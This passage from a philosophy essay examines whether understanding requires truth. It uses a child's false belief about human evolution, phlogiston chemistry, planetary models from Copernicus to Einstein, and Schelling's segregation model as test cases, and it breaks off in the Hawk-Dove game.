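There are good arguments against the most permissive position. People take back claims to have understood when they find out how wrong they were, as the student with the bad mark did. They also use facts to dispute such claims. Suppose one person says that a friend understands quantum mechanics, and another disagrees because she thinks the friend's books were full of false information. Carter and Gordon point out that this disagreement would make no sense if someone could understand quantum mechanics while having only false beliefs about it.

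Another argument concerns two people who deny everything the other believes about a subject. If truth does not matter, they might understand it equally well, which sounds absurd. But either a claim or its denial is true, so two people who disagree about eight claims could each be right about four, and a tie between them would not be absurd. It is absurd that, if truth does not matter, someone who is wrong about all eight could tie with someone who is right about all eight.

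Finally, imagine a man who has taken a drug and made up a detailed, coherent story about what is going on around him, none of which is happening. If understanding only requires that beliefs fit together, he understands the events around him. Carter and Gordon think this may be the worst problem for the permissive view. Its defenders could reply that the man finds his situation intelligible, but nobody disputes that, and it is hard to see what else they could say.

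These arguments show that understanding requires some truth, but not how much. Riggs's position lies between moderate factivism and the permissive view, so Carter and Gordon are wrong to write as though anyone who gives up the first must accept the second. The drugged man has hardly any true beliefs about what is going on, so Riggs can deny that the man understands it without requiring every central belief to be true. The arguments also do not affect Elgin, who requires a person's commitments to be grounded in fact.

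Even the evidence from retractions supports Riggs as much as Kvanvig. A student who learns that she got nearly everything wrong says that she never understood the subject, but one who finds a single important mistake is more likely to say that she misunderstood that point.

### What makes a belief central

Moderate factivism can allow that people understand false theories, although such cases seem to be easy counterexamples to it. Carter and Gordon imagine Helena, an astronomy student who reads all of Ptolemy's *Almagest*, which puts a motionless earth at the centre of the universe. She draws maps of the planets' paths and gets a perfect score in the exam. The theory's central claims are false, but if Helena knows this, she believes that *according to Ptolemy* the sun goes round the earth. That belief is true, so she can understand the theory.

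On Carter and Gordon's account, if Helena came to believe Ptolemy's theory, she would no longer understand it. They think this is right, but it implies that Ptolemy did not understand his own theory, which is very hard to believe. Someone who believes a false theory normally has true beliefs about what it says, along with false beliefs about the world. It seems simpler to say that Helena would still understand the theory but would misunderstand the planets.

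Carter and Gordon leave open what makes a belief central. Gordon later proposed judging this by how much a mistake about the matter would damage your ability to make reliable predictions and use information about the subject. If you thought that the Socialist realism movement in Russian art began in 1931 instead of 1932, you could still do both almost as well for modern Russian history. If you wrongly thought that a member of your family had committed a series of murders, you would be wrong about his character, his reasons for doing things and much else, so your belief about the murders is central to your understanding of him. Gordon suggests considering a suitably wide range of predictions, not just the ones a person happens to make, so that centrality doesn't depend on odd interests, such as those of someone who uses higher mathematics only for football statistics.

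The belief that humans came from chimpanzees looks central on this test. A child who has it will expect chimpanzees to have stayed the same while humans changed. She may also wonder why there are still chimpanzees if they turned into us. Teachers often hear this question, usually about monkeys. In Violent Metaphors' *Why there are still monkeys* (2015), an instructor who taught evolution in Kansas describes setting it as an extra-credit question on a final exam. For full credit, students had to see that humans share an ancestor with living monkeys, and that one species does not simply replace the one before it. The instructor explains this with a family tree, where sisters have the same ancestors and neither descends from the other.

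Gordon's test, however, gives no obvious cutoff between central beliefs and the rest, because a mistake can spoil anywhere from a few predictions to many. For Daniel Wilkenfeld, which beliefs are central depends on the practical context. The child might then understand human evolution in her classroom but not at a conference of biologists. Yet it seems more natural to say that she understands the same small amount in both places.

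Moderate factivists also have to explain why one false central belief should rule out understanding when everything else is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has a single false central belief about a large subject but is right about everything peripheral. We would not normally deny that this person understands the subject. If a mistake does harm in proportion to how much depends on it, it should reduce understanding in the same proportion, which leads back to Riggs's view. A moderate factivist could reply that "understands" is like "tall", a yes-or-no word for a position on a scale. That seems right, but then a false central belief would only make someone more likely to fall short of understanding, and Kvanvig needs it to be decisive.

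### Whether the truths do all the work

Ross thinks the child's understanding contains no falsehood. A child who learns that humans descended from apes also comes to believe that humans had non-human ancestors, that these ancestors were hairy and sometimes walked on two legs, that humans and apes have a lot in common, and that humans are as they are because of gradual change. All of this is at least roughly true. Ross compares her to a London bartender whose customer says he is from Helsinki. The customer is actually from Espoo, the city next door, which the bartender has probably never heard of. From the false answer, the bartender correctly concludes that the customer is Finnish and used to cold winters.

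Ross supports this with two comparisons. Suppose two children believe that humans descended from apes, but one thinks the change was gradual and the other thinks there were apes one evening and humans the next morning. The first child understands evolution better because she believes something true that the other doesn't. Now suppose two children already have all the true beliefs on Ross's list, and someone tells only one of them that humans descended from apes. Unless this leads her to other true beliefs, it is hard to see how she understands evolution better than the other child. Ross concludes that a child's understanding consists of her true beliefs, and that the false one only helps her acquire them. He leaves open whether a false belief can make understanding worse, but suspects it does so only when it keeps someone from believing a truth.

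Rancourt disagrees. He thinks we already have ways to measure understanding, because teachers, employers and psychologists look at how well people answer new questions about a topic and reason about it. He uses these measures to compare two students with the same mathematical skill. One has learned general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which Rancourt assumes, for the sake of argument, is exactly true. The other has learned Newton's mechanics and wrongly believes it is exactly true. Einstein's equations are so hard to solve that the first student cannot work out a single orbit, even roughly. The Newtonian student works out several and answers further questions. By these measures, she understands the motions of the planets better, even though her beliefs are further from the truth.

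One could object that her understanding comes from a true belief she also holds, that Newton's laws are accurate enough for practical purposes. Rancourt replies that her calculations start from the laws themselves. She continues to use them, so she has not discarded the false belief after it helped her understand.

He is right that her ability depends on the false belief, but it doesn't depend on her being wrong. A student who used the same laws and knew they were approximate would do every calculation just as well, and would also know when to stop trusting the results. Rancourt agrees with this. He ranks five states, from best to worst:

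1. having true beliefs and being able to solve problems with them;
2. having true beliefs that one cannot use, along with useful falsehoods that one knows to be false;
3. having false beliefs that one can use;
4. having true beliefs that one cannot use;
5. having false beliefs that are no use.

The dispute is about whether the third state is better than the fourth. It seems to be, at least if the topic is where the planets go and not the laws that govern them. Likewise, someone who works out falling times using the figure of 32 feet per second squared is better off than someone who can recite an exact law but cannot use it.

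Rancourt also argues that a true belief can make understanding worse. In Rancourt's example, someone who knows the basic facts about President Kennedy's assassination learns that Kennedy's brain went missing in the 1960s. According to Rancourt, there is strong evidence that Robert Kennedy took it to have it buried. If she does not know this, she starts to suspect a conspiracy and becomes worse at answering questions about the assassination, even before she draws any false conclusion.

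This refutes the idea that understanding always improves as a person's beliefs get closer to the truth. Rancourt is wrong that it also refutes factivism, because factivists claim that understanding requires truth, not that every new truth helps. Someone who loses her understanding by learning something true has not understood anything by means of a falsehood. The Newtonian student is the real threat to Kvanvig's view, because her false belief is central and she uses it all the time.

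### Eight beliefs about evolution

To compare the positions, suppose that a well-read child believes the following:

1. Living things change over many generations.
2. Young animals resemble their parents but differ from them a little.
3. Animals whose differences help them survive leave more young.
4. The changes add up slowly, over a very long time.
5. Humans had ancestors that were not human.
6. Humans descended from chimpanzees like the ones in the zoo.
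7. Our ancestors walked upright before they had large brains.
8. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago.

Only the sixth belief is false. The table shows whether each position allows that she understands human evolution, and what happens if her beliefs change.

| Her beliefs | Every belief must be true | Central beliefs must be true | Truth is a matter of degree | No belief need be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
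| As listed | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Humans came from butterflies, not chimpanzees | No | No | Less | Yes |
| Right about descent, but thinks Neanderthals died out 10,000 years ago | No | Yes | Almost fully | Yes |
| Belief 6 removed | Yes | Yes | Somewhat better | Yes |
| Belief 6 replaced: humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor | Yes | Yes | Best | Yes |

Only Riggs's position separates all five cases. A moderate factivist has to treat the chimpanzee child and the butterfly child alike, although he can add that the chimpanzee child is closer to understanding. But Riggs can't just count mistakes, since the children who are wrong about chimpanzees and Neanderthals each have seven true beliefs and one false one. He needs something like Gordon's test to explain why the mistake about chimpanzees is worse. How much that mistake matters also depends on the topic. It is central to human evolution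 but fairly peripheral to evolution in general, because beliefs 1 to 4 are about how evolution works and none of them depends on belief 6. So a moderate factivist can allow that the child understands evolution in general.

The case where the child simply drops belief 6 is the best test of Elgin's claim that a rough falsehood is better than nothing. Suppose we ask both children which living animals are our closest relatives. The child with the false belief correctly says chimpanzees, and the other has no idea. If we ask whether chimpanzees have changed in the last six million years, the child with the false belief says no, because she thinks our ancestors were just like the chimpanzees in zoos. The other child can work out from belief 1 that they have probably changed. So the false belief helps with one question and hurts with the other. If we then tell the second child that chimpanzees are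 our closest living relatives, she can answer both questions, and the false belief no longer has any advantage, as Ross would predict.

The true belief that chimpanzees still exist can also mislead a child who thinks they turned into humans, because it looks like evidence against evolution. It causes no trouble for a child who believes that humans and chimpanzees share a common ancestor.

Telling the child about a common ancestor is an improvement only if she can use the idea. Ross grants that an eight-year-old would learn less from hearing about a "common hominid ancestor" than from the false story about apes. If she could only repeat the phrase, she would be in Rancourt's fourth state, and worse off than a child with a falsehood she could use. Her teacher could instead tell her that chimpanzees are our distant cousins, not our great-great-grandparents, which is true and no harder to follow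 than the false story.

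## Phlogiston and the circular orbits of Copernicus: whether scientists with false theories understood

A teacher who tells a child that humans descended from apes knows a more accurate account and can give it when the child is older. Nobody could do that for Joseph Priestley, one of the discoverers of oxygen, who believed to the end of his life that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Copernicus was also wrong to think that the planets move in circles. Yet both men knew as much about their subjects as anyone at the time, and it would be strange to say that they understood nothing about them.

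### What chemists explained with phlogiston

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl set out the phlogiston theory in the early eighteenth century. He held that everything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it into the air when burned. According to the theory, charcoal leaves little ash because it contains a great deal of phlogiston, and a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air in the jar can take up only so much.

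Stahl applied the same idea to metals. Lead or tin heated in air for long enough turns into a dull powder, which chemists then called a calx and now call an oxide. Stahl thought the metal had lost its phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal restores the metal, and he thought this happened because charcoal is rich in phlogiston and gives some to the calx. So his followers saw burning and rusting as the same process, and smelting as its reverse.

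Chemists found many other uses for phlogiston. Ball, in *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea*, lists acidity, respiration and the growth of plants. He also describes how the Scottish geologist James Hutton imagined that plants took up phlogiston as a kind of fixed sunlight, some of which ended up underground as coal. Phlogiston also explained why metals resemble one another much more than their calxes do. On this view, all metals are shiny and easy to bend because they contain phlogiston.

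Phlogiston theory's greatest success came in 1783. Priestley had come to think that "inflammable air", the gas we call hydrogen, was phlogiston itself. If he was right, a calx heated in this gas should soak it up and turn into metal without charcoal. He put minium, a red calx of lead, in a vessel of inflammable air standing over water, and heated it with a large burning lens. The minium turned into lead and the gas disappeared. Priestley wrote that he could not doubt the calx was "actually imbibing something from the air".

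### Weight and water

But metals get heavier when they turn into calx, although they are supposed to be losing phlogiston. By modern figures, 100 grams of lead make about 110 grams of minium, and 100 grams of tin make about 127 grams of calx. A few chemists concluded that phlogiston had negative weight. According to Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, others far more reasonably accepted that a metal also takes something in from the air while its phlogiston escapes. They had trouble saying what it was. Richard Kirwan suggested water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), but chemists could get no fixed air out of a calx unless it contained carbon impurities, and Kirwan eventually gave up phlogiston.

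Antoine Lavoisier said that nothing leaves the metal at all. It simply combines with oxygen from the air. He then turned Priestley's own experiment against him. The lead must weigh less than the minium it came from, because the minium had lost its oxygen, and this oxygen must have combined with the inflammable air to make water. Priestley had missed the water because he was working over water. When he repeated the experiment over mercury, he found it. With modern atomic weights, the two accounts compare as follows:

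| From 100 g of minium and 1.2 g of inflammable air | Lead | Water |
|---|---|---|
| If the calx absorbs the gas (Priestley) | 101.2 g | none |
| If the calx gives up oxygen to the gas (Lavoisier) | 90.7 g | 10.5 g |

This looks like a refutation, but Priestley switched to a version of the theory that Henry Cavendish had just worked out. Cavendish took inflammable air to be water with phlogiston added, and oxygen to be water with phlogiston removed. Writing W for water, P for phlogiston and M for the metal:

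inflammable air = W + P
oxygen = W − P
calx = M − P + W

The water in the calx explains why the calx is heavier than the metal. Heating the calx in inflammable air gives (M − P + W) + (W + P), which is M + 2W, or metal and water, as Priestley found. In 1784 Cavendish remarked that experiments could hardly settle whether he or Lavoisier was right. Chang agrees that this was difficult at the time, and points out that one could predict from either theory that iron rusting in water would give off inflammable air.

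Lavoisier was also badly wrong about some things. He thought the heat of a fire was a fluid, caloric, which oxygen gas contained and gave up when it combined with the fuel, but gunpowder burns without oxygen gas. He named oxygen "acid-generator" because he thought every acid contained it, and he expected chemists to extract it from muriatic acid, which contains only hydrogen and chlorine. Caloric fills the first chapter of his textbook, so it can hardly count as peripheral. This is awkward for moderate factivists such as Kvanvig, who require central beliefs to be true. If Priestley's error about phlogiston kept him from understanding burning, it is hard to see how Lavoisier understood it.

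### From circles to curved spacetime

Copernicus's theory of 1543 was less wrong than Stahl's. He put the sun near the centre, made the earth a planet, and built each planet's path from uniform circular motions. Each planet moved on a small circle whose centre moved around a large one, and the large circle was centred some way from the sun.

With this he could explain why Mars, which usually drifts eastwards against the stars, stops about every 26 months and goes backwards for a while. It does this when the earth, which moves faster on a smaller orbit, overtakes it. Even a cruder model than Copernicus's, with both planets moving steadily on circles centred on the sun, gives a good estimate of how long this lasts. In that model Mars goes backwards for about 73 days each time, and the actual figure is between 60 and 81 days, depending on where in their orbits the planets are. Ptolemy, whose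 earth stood still, could predict the backward motion by putting Mars on a second circle. But he had to assume separately that Mars's motion on this circle was synchronised with the sun, whereas in Copernicus's system the timing follows from the arrangement of the orbits.

Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses in 1609. The eccentricity e of an ellipse measures how far the sun is from its centre, as a fraction of half the ellipse's length. It is 0 for a circle centred on the sun, 0.017 for the earth's orbit and 0.093 for Mars's. Both orbits are very nearly round. The width of an ellipse is √(1 − e²) times its length, so Mars's orbit is only 0.4 per cent narrower than it is long. Astronomers had long been putting circles off centre, so the difference left for Kepler to detect was this slight flattening.

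He could do so because he had the observations of Tycho Brahe, who could usually measure a planet's position to within an arcminute or two (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Kepler's circular models misplaced Mars by about eight arcminutes, roughly a quarter of the width of the full moon, in parts of its orbit. An earlier astronomer would have blamed the observations, but Kepler trusted Brahe's and gave up circular orbits.

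Kepler found that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. If it does so on an ellipse of eccentricity e, its direction from the sun differs by at most about e²/4 radians from what it would be on a circle with the sun equally far off centre. The difference is 7.5 arcminutes for Mars but only a quarter of an arcminute for the earth, which Brahe could not have seen. So Kepler owed his discovery partly to working on Mars.

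In 1687 Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from his law of gravitation and showed that they are not quite right either. They would be exact only if each planet felt the pull of the sun and nothing else. The planets also pull on one another, so the real paths are irregular. Then in 1915 Albert Einstein replaced Newton's force with the curvature of space and time. If u is one divided by the planet's distance from the sun, φ is its angle around the sun, h is its angular momentum per unit of mass, and M is the sun's mass, then Einstein's theory gives, to a very good approximation,

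d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h² + 3GMu²/c²

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Without the last term, this is Newton's equation for a single planet, and the solution is Kepler's ellipse. For Mercury the last term is less than a ten-millionth the size of the term before it. Its effect is to turn Mercury's ellipse by an extra 43 arcseconds a century, which astronomers had observed but could not explain. At that rate it would take more than eleven centuries to build up an error as large as the one that made Kepler abandon circles.

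### Whether a theory needs only to be effective

Elgin uses this history to argue against the truth requirement. As Ross reports her argument, scientists understood the cosmos better with each step from Copernicus to Kepler to Newton, although all three theories were false. Anyone who thinks that false theories give no understanding has to say that none of the three understood the cosmos, and so can't explain the improvement.

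De Regt and Gijsbers (2017), in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, propose that a theory must be effective to give understanding. This condition would replace the usual one, that only an accurate representation can give understanding. Gurova (2021), in *The Uses of Truth*, quotes their definition of effectiveness as "the tendency to produce useful scientific outcomes of certain kind". These outcomes include "correct predictions, successful practical applications and fruitful ideas for further research".

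The phlogiston theory passes De Regt and Gijsbers's test of effectiveness. It helped chemists explain combustion, calcination and the recovery of metals, and it led to the experiments in which Cavendish isolated hydrogen in 1766 and Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774. Newton's theory of gravitation also passes, as do the old theories of heat and electricity as fluids. Astrology fails, and so does the theory that angels push the planets around. De Regt and Gijsbers admit that the accuracy of the theories that pass is debatable, but they think the effectiveness of those theories is beyond doubt.

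This fits well with what one of them had already argued. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) holds that understanding a phenomenon is being able to use a theory to predict how the phenomenon will behave. He says that the theory must be intelligible, by which he means that scientists value features of it that help them build models, not that its claims seem to fit together.

The angels are a bigger problem for De Regt and Gijsbers than they seem. Suppose someone believes that angels push the planets along exactly the paths Newton calculated. This person will make only correct predictions and could use them to navigate a ship. Many medieval astronomers believed something similar. They computed with Ptolemy's circles and thought that angels or other intelligences kept the heavens turning. De Regt and Gijsbers could reply that the angels contribute nothing to the predictions, which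 all come from Newton's part of the theory. That is true, but they would then have to work out which parts of a theory are responsible for its success, and a factivist will say that those are the true parts.

Ptolemy's theory was effective for over a thousand years, and he surely understood something about the planets. But he would have explained why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards by describing a circle that Mars does not travel on. He could predict when the backward motion would happen without understanding why. Effectiveness seems a reasonable test of whether someone has some grasp of a subject as a whole, but a much less convincing test of whether they understand why a particular thing happens.

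Gurova thinks the two sides are closer than they look. Khalifa, who defends quasi-factivism in a 2017 book, also uses effectiveness in place of truth when he discusses idealizations, and his criteria are predictions of new phenomena, answers to why-questions and control. Gurova argues that both sides' criteria come down to whether people can draw good inferences with the theory. It is hard to see how anyone could reliably reach true conclusions from premises with no truth in them. A non-factivist can reply that a theory is a rule for making inferences, not a premise, and that rules are neither true nor false. Even then, applying the rule requires some true information, such as where Mars is tonight.

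### Which beliefs deserve the credit

Ross answers Elgin as he did in the case of the child, by looking for true beliefs that people picked up along with the false theory. He considers the change from myths about gods moving the heavens to a system in which everything circles a motionless earth. This is a harder example than Copernicus because the claim that the sun goes round the earth is not even approximately true. But he suggests that astronomers came to believe other truths: that many heavenly bodies have regular orbits, that many move according to mechanical laws, and that many are not moved by divine will.

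The last of these is doubtful. Ptolemy thought the planets were living, divine things that moved themselves, and medieval astronomers thought angels moved them. Ross allows for this, since he says that astronomers who lacked these beliefs would deserve less credit. It would be better to credit them with something they certainly believed, such as that a planet's wanderings repeat in fixed periods, so that one can calculate its future position.

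Copernicus is an easy case for this strategy. He believed that the planets go round the sun, that the earth is one of them, and that Mars appears to move backwards when the earth overtakes it. All of these are true, and together they explain the apparent backward motion whether the orbits are circles or ellipses. Doyle and colleagues defend non-factivism, but they don't count Copernicus as support for it, because Kepler's ellipses did better than his circles, which therefore fail their parity condition. Elgin's sequence is therefore a good argument against strict factivists who require the whole theory to be true, but not against anyone who thinks that understanding grows with accuracy.

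Phlogiston is a harder case because the theory is about something that does not exist. Ross finds in Khalifa's work the reply that the chemists had only a practical understanding of how to carry out certain experiments, or only a forerunner of scientific understanding. This seems to give them too little credit. Priestley did more than follow recipes, since he worked out in advance that a gas nobody had used for the purpose would turn a calx into metal.

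Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, gives a better explanation of such successes. He states a theorem, which he proves elsewhere, about an old theory that was successful in some area and has been replaced by a different theory that was also successful there. Under natural conditions, the old theory contains theoretical terms that were responsible for its success and that correspond, in that area, to terms of the new one. He applies this to phlogiston and oxygen, and to mass in Newton's and Einstein's physics. He takes the correspondence to mean that the old terms referred indirectly to something real and that the old theory was partly true.

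It is easy to see what he means in Newton's case. On one common definition, Einstein's mass increases with speed, but for a planet moving as fast as the earth the increase is only five parts in a billion. Phlogiston corresponds to electrons. When a metal turns into a calx, its atoms lose electrons to oxygen. When a metal dissolves in acid, its atoms lose them to hydrogen instead, and inflammable air bubbles off. When a calx is heated in that gas, the metal regains electrons from the hydrogen. So Priestley was right that metals lose something when they turn into calx, that it can pass from one substance to another, and that inflammable air can return it. He was wrong to think that what the metal lost and regained was the gas itself, and that the gas stayed in the lead with nothing else coming out.

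The theorem connects the old theory with the new one, so unless the new one is true, it doesn't show that the old one was partly true. This is not a great worry with electrons. A second limitation is that Priestley actually reasoned from the claim that inflammable air *is* phlogiston, and nobody in 1783 could have separated the part of that claim that would survive from the part that wouldn't. A factivist can pick out the true parts only with hindsight, but that doesn't make them less true or mean that Priestley didn't believe them.

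Chang thinks that historians and philosophers have been much too quick to side with Lavoisier, and that many respectable chemists held out against him well after 1789. *The Value of False Theories in Science Education* (Bhakthavatsalam, 2019) describes how Chang goes further in a 2012 book, arguing that chemists gave up phlogiston too early and would have done better to keep both systems, using each where it worked best. Phlogiston chemists could explain why metals have so much in common, and their explanation was rather like the modern one, that all metals have a "sea" of mobile electrons. Lavoisier, who saw metals simply as different elements, had no explanation.

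Chang also gives the phlogiston chemists the advantage in explaining flames, because Lavoisier could not explain heat and light well without the idea of energy. This is less convincing. A fire gives off energy largely because the fairly weak bonds in oxygen gas are replaced by stronger ones in water and carbon dioxide. Lavoisier was wrong about caloric, but he was right to look for the source of the heat in oxygen gas.

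It seems best, then, to judge understanding one question at a time. Lavoisier understood why a metal gets heavier when it turns into calx and Priestley did not, but Priestley had the better idea of why metals are alike. It is fair to say that phlogiston chemistry gave people understanding if this means only that it helped with some questions. Chang's recommendation that chemists should have kept both theories needs a further argument, because once they knew about electrons they could have the good parts of each without phlogiston.

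### Understanding a theory and understanding what it is about

Anyone who followed the sums with W, P and M above can use Cavendish's theory, without believing it, to work out what will happen to a calx in inflammable air. A historian of chemistry can know the theory as well as Cavendish did and not believe it either. So when people say that Priestley "understood phlogiston", they may mean only that he had mastered the theory, not that he understood how things burn.

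In a footnote, Ross mentions a way to use this distinction against people who believe false theories. John Greco thinks that a scientist who did not realise that the ideal gas is an idealization would understand only the representation, not real gases. By the same reasoning, Priestley would have understood phlogiston theory but nothing about lead.

But Priestley could do things with lead that merely mastering a theory would not enable someone to do. An astrologer may know what follows from Mars being in Leo without being any better at predicting the coming week's events. Priestley knew what would happen if he heated minium in inflammable air, and had a partly correct idea of why. A historian who knows that phlogiston does not exist can say what Priestley would have expected, but if she doesn't know modern chemistry, she may know less than he did about how to extract lead from its ore.

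### Abandoned theories at school

Schools often teach false theories. Students learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, and some never learn Einstein's. They also learn Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus like planets, though physicists gave it up long ago. Bhakthavatsalam thinks schools are right to do this and should do it more. Her reasons are philosophical and historical, and she says she has not tested them on students.

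In her view, Rutherford's model gives students two kinds of understanding. One is partial understanding of real atoms, because their positive charge is in fact concentrated in a small nucleus with electrons around it. The other comes from what is wrong with the model. An electron moving in a circle should give off energy, so it would spiral into the nucleus in well under a billionth of a second, and matter as we know it could not exist. A student who sees this understands why atoms cannot be like little solar systems. A factivist can agree, because what the student has learned from the false model is true.

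Bhakthavatsalam reports that the historian Douglas Allchin has successfully used phlogiston to teach modern students about oxidation and reduction. This makes sense, because a student who thinks only about oxygen may be puzzled that chemists call a reaction "oxidation" when no oxygen takes part, as when sodium burns in chlorine. If she has learned to ask which substance gives something up and which receives it, she will find it much more natural to think of electrons moving from sodium to chlorine.

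Whether to tell students that a theory is false is more controversial. The philosopher Matthew Slater thinks teachers should present such theories as false and in their historical setting. Bhakthavatsalam doesn't disagree in general, but she thinks students may not take a theory seriously if they first hear that it is wrong. She would sometimes have the teacher tell them afterwards, or mention it without emphasis.

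Delaying the correction does little harm if the teacher eventually makes it. The student then spends a few lessons in Priestley's position and ends up in the historian's, knowing modern chemistry as well. But a student can't learn from Rutherford's model why atoms are *not* like solar systems unless someone tells her, or helps her work out, that they are not. If she leaves school before the correction comes, she may believe for the rest of her life that electrons orbit the nucleus like planets. Her teacher could avoid that by telling her at the start that the atom is something like the model, and that they will later find out where it goes wrong.

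## Schelling's model of segregation: understanding how something could happen

Many social scientists think that the American economist Thomas Schelling's model of a city as a checkerboard helped them understand why black and white Americans live apart. Priestley believed in phlogiston, and a student may believe in Rutherford's atom for life, but Schelling never thought his model literally described a city. The model also differs from the ideal gas, because nobody has an accurate equation for cities from which to recover it as a special case.

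In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) imagined people of two recognisable groups who care only about the mix of their neighbours. Anyone with too few neighbours from their own group moves to the nearest place that has enough. Starting from random digits, he worked out by hand what pattern these moves would produce.

### Twelve people in a row

Here is a smaller version, with six people from group X and six from group O:

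X O X X O X O X O O X O

A person's neighbours are the two people on each side, or fewer near the ends. A person is content if at least half of their neighbours belong to their own group, so nobody minds a mixed neighbourhood. Of the twelve people, all but the second, fifth, eighth and eleventh are already content.

These four take turns from left to right. Each goes to the nearest spot where at least half of the neighbours would be of the same group, and squeezes in. The second person, an O, has three neighbours, all of them X. If he passes one or two people on his right, he will still have only one O among four neighbours. After passing three he has two, so he stops there. The row is now

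X X X O O X O X O O X O

The fifth person, also an O, still has only one O beside him, so he steps past the newcomer, which only swaps two Os. The eighth and eleventh people then move left. Their moves leave three others discontented, who move in a second round.

| Stage | Row | Neighbouring pairs from the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | X O X X O X O X O O X O | 38% |
| After the first four moves | X X X O X O X X O O O O | 57% |
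| After three more moves | X X X X X X O O O O O O | 86% |

Everyone is now content, and eight people have no neighbour from the other group, although nobody wanted that. Alternating groups of three would also have satisfied everyone. The line became more segregated than necessary because each move affects other people. When an O leaves a mixed stretch, the remaining Os become more isolated, and some of them then leave too.

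The outcome depends heavily on how strong the preference is. If everyone asks for only a quarter, just two people are discontented at the start. Each moves one place, and the row settles at X X O X O X O X O X O O, with 48 per cent of pairs alike. But if people with the same weak preference start in the fully separated row, they stay there because everyone is content. Separation can therefore outlast whatever produced it. Schelling similarly argues that if differences in income first separated two groups, removing those differences might not bring the groups back together.

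In one experiment, Schelling put 70 people in a line, counted four neighbours on each side, and assumed that everyone wanted at least half their neighbours to be from their own group. They ended up in six solid blocks, and on average 81.5 per cent of a person's neighbours were from the same group. He also used a board of 208 squares, left about a third empty, and counted the eight surrounding squares as the neighbourhood. When people wanted at least half their neighbours to be from their own group, at least four in five were. When they wanted about a third, fewer than three in five were, and he called the segregation "slight". In another version, people wanted three of the eight squares around them to hold members of their own group and did not care who was in the rest. Even then, about three in four of their neighbours were from their own group.

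### Three claims about a city

Suppose someone works through all this and then thinks about Baltimore. She might come to believe any of three things:

1. Segregation could arise this way.
2. Strong prejudice is not necessary for segregation.
3. Baltimore became segregated this way.

Philosophers call an account that supports only the first claim a how-possibly explanation. It shows how something could come about, but not that it did come about that way. An account that supports the third claim is a how-actually explanation.

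The third claim is at best a small part of the truth. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that Baltimore's segregation came partly from state policy, including laws that explicitly prohibited integration. In *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation as Americans practised it. Schelling himself set aside both organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and said his own subject might deserve only third place behind them.

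The second claim follows from the first, as long as "could" has the same meaning in both. If people without strong prejudice could segregate a board, then strong prejudice is not necessary to segregate one. It does not follow that such people could segregate a city, where rents, mortgages and estate agents also affect where people live.

Schelling also warns that one usually can't infer what individuals want from how they end up distributed, since mild and strong preferences can produce the same pattern. A visitor to a segregated city can't tell from its map whether the residents are bigots.

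### From the board to the city

Some philosophers think we can learn about real cities from the model because it isolates one cause at work in them. Uskali Mäki reads Schelling's assumptions of no collective action, no forceful zoning and no big differences in income or price as ways of neutralising other causes. This leaves the connection between what individuals prefer and where they live.

In *Credible Worlds*, the economist Robert Sugden (2000) doubts that this describes what Schelling did. He argues that we could not turn a real city, such as Norwich, into the checkerboard by sealing things off, because Schelling built the board himself instead of removing things from a city. Sugden compares such models to realistic novels, which we can call true to life, although nothing in them happened, because their characters behave as real people do. Similarly, he thinks, a model city is credible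 if its assumptions fit together and agree with what we know about causes in the real world. We can then reason from it to Cleveland much as we might from Baltimore and Philadelphia.

Sugden distinguishes three ways to take this step. If we find both mild preferences and segregation in a real city, we may conclude that the first caused the second. If we find only the preferences, we may predict segregation. If we find only segregation, we may infer the preferences. Schelling's warning about motives makes the third inference unsafe. The first is weak where rival causes are also present, as several were in Baltimore.

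Sugden also claims more than the model supports. He says that segregation develops on the board however weak the preference, and that this gives us some reason to think the strength of people's preferences makes no difference to how segregated real cities are. But a weak preference did not produce segregation in the row of twelve, and Schelling found that segregation rose rapidly as demands went from about 35 to 50 per cent. Sugden did get sharp segregation from weak demands on a computer, and later descriptions often give 30 per cent as enough, so the threshold probably depends on details such as how many squares are empty. If such details can change the result on a board, it is hard to draw confident conclusions from it about Cleveland.

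Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) draw a more modest conclusion in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*. They define a toy model as an extremely simple and highly idealized model of a phenomenon, and distinguish two kinds. An embedded toy model belongs to a well-confirmed theory. For example, a model of the sun and a single planet belongs to Newton's mechanics, so a physicist can use the theory to add the other planets and calculate the error in the simple orbit. The ideal gas belongs to statistical mechanics in the same way. Schelling's model is autonomous, because we have no confirmed theory of where people live that we could use to add rents and zoning to it.

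This blocks two ways of connecting the model to real cities. Strevens could say that the forces between gas molecules make no difference to the gas law at low pressure, but income does make a difference to where people live. Other philosophers would say that real cities have a tendency to segregate by preference, which zoning and poverty strengthen or mask. That may be so, but no one has a rule for combining zoning laws with preferences, as physicists have for adding forces. Reutlinger and his co-authors conclude that Schelling's model gives *how-possibly understanding*, which a person has if she grasps a model that explains how segregation could occur.

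They seem right about the model taken alone, but social scientists rarely use it alone. In *Understanding with Theoretical Models*, Ylikoski and Aydinonat argue that the model is better understood as part of a cluster of related models and a "menu of possible explanations". A historian of Baltimore with this menu would know to check whether families also left streets whose racial makeup was changing when no law or lender pushed them to.

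### Hawks, doves and spaces of possibility

Yasha Rohwer and Collin Rice think that a model can contribute to understanding even if it represents no actual cause. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Animals of the same species often settle disputes by display and seldom fight to the death. One explanation was that restraint is good for the species, and the game offers another.

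In the game, two animals meet at random and compete for something worth V, measured in offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury costs C. A dove only displays, and retreats if attacked. On average the payoffs are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

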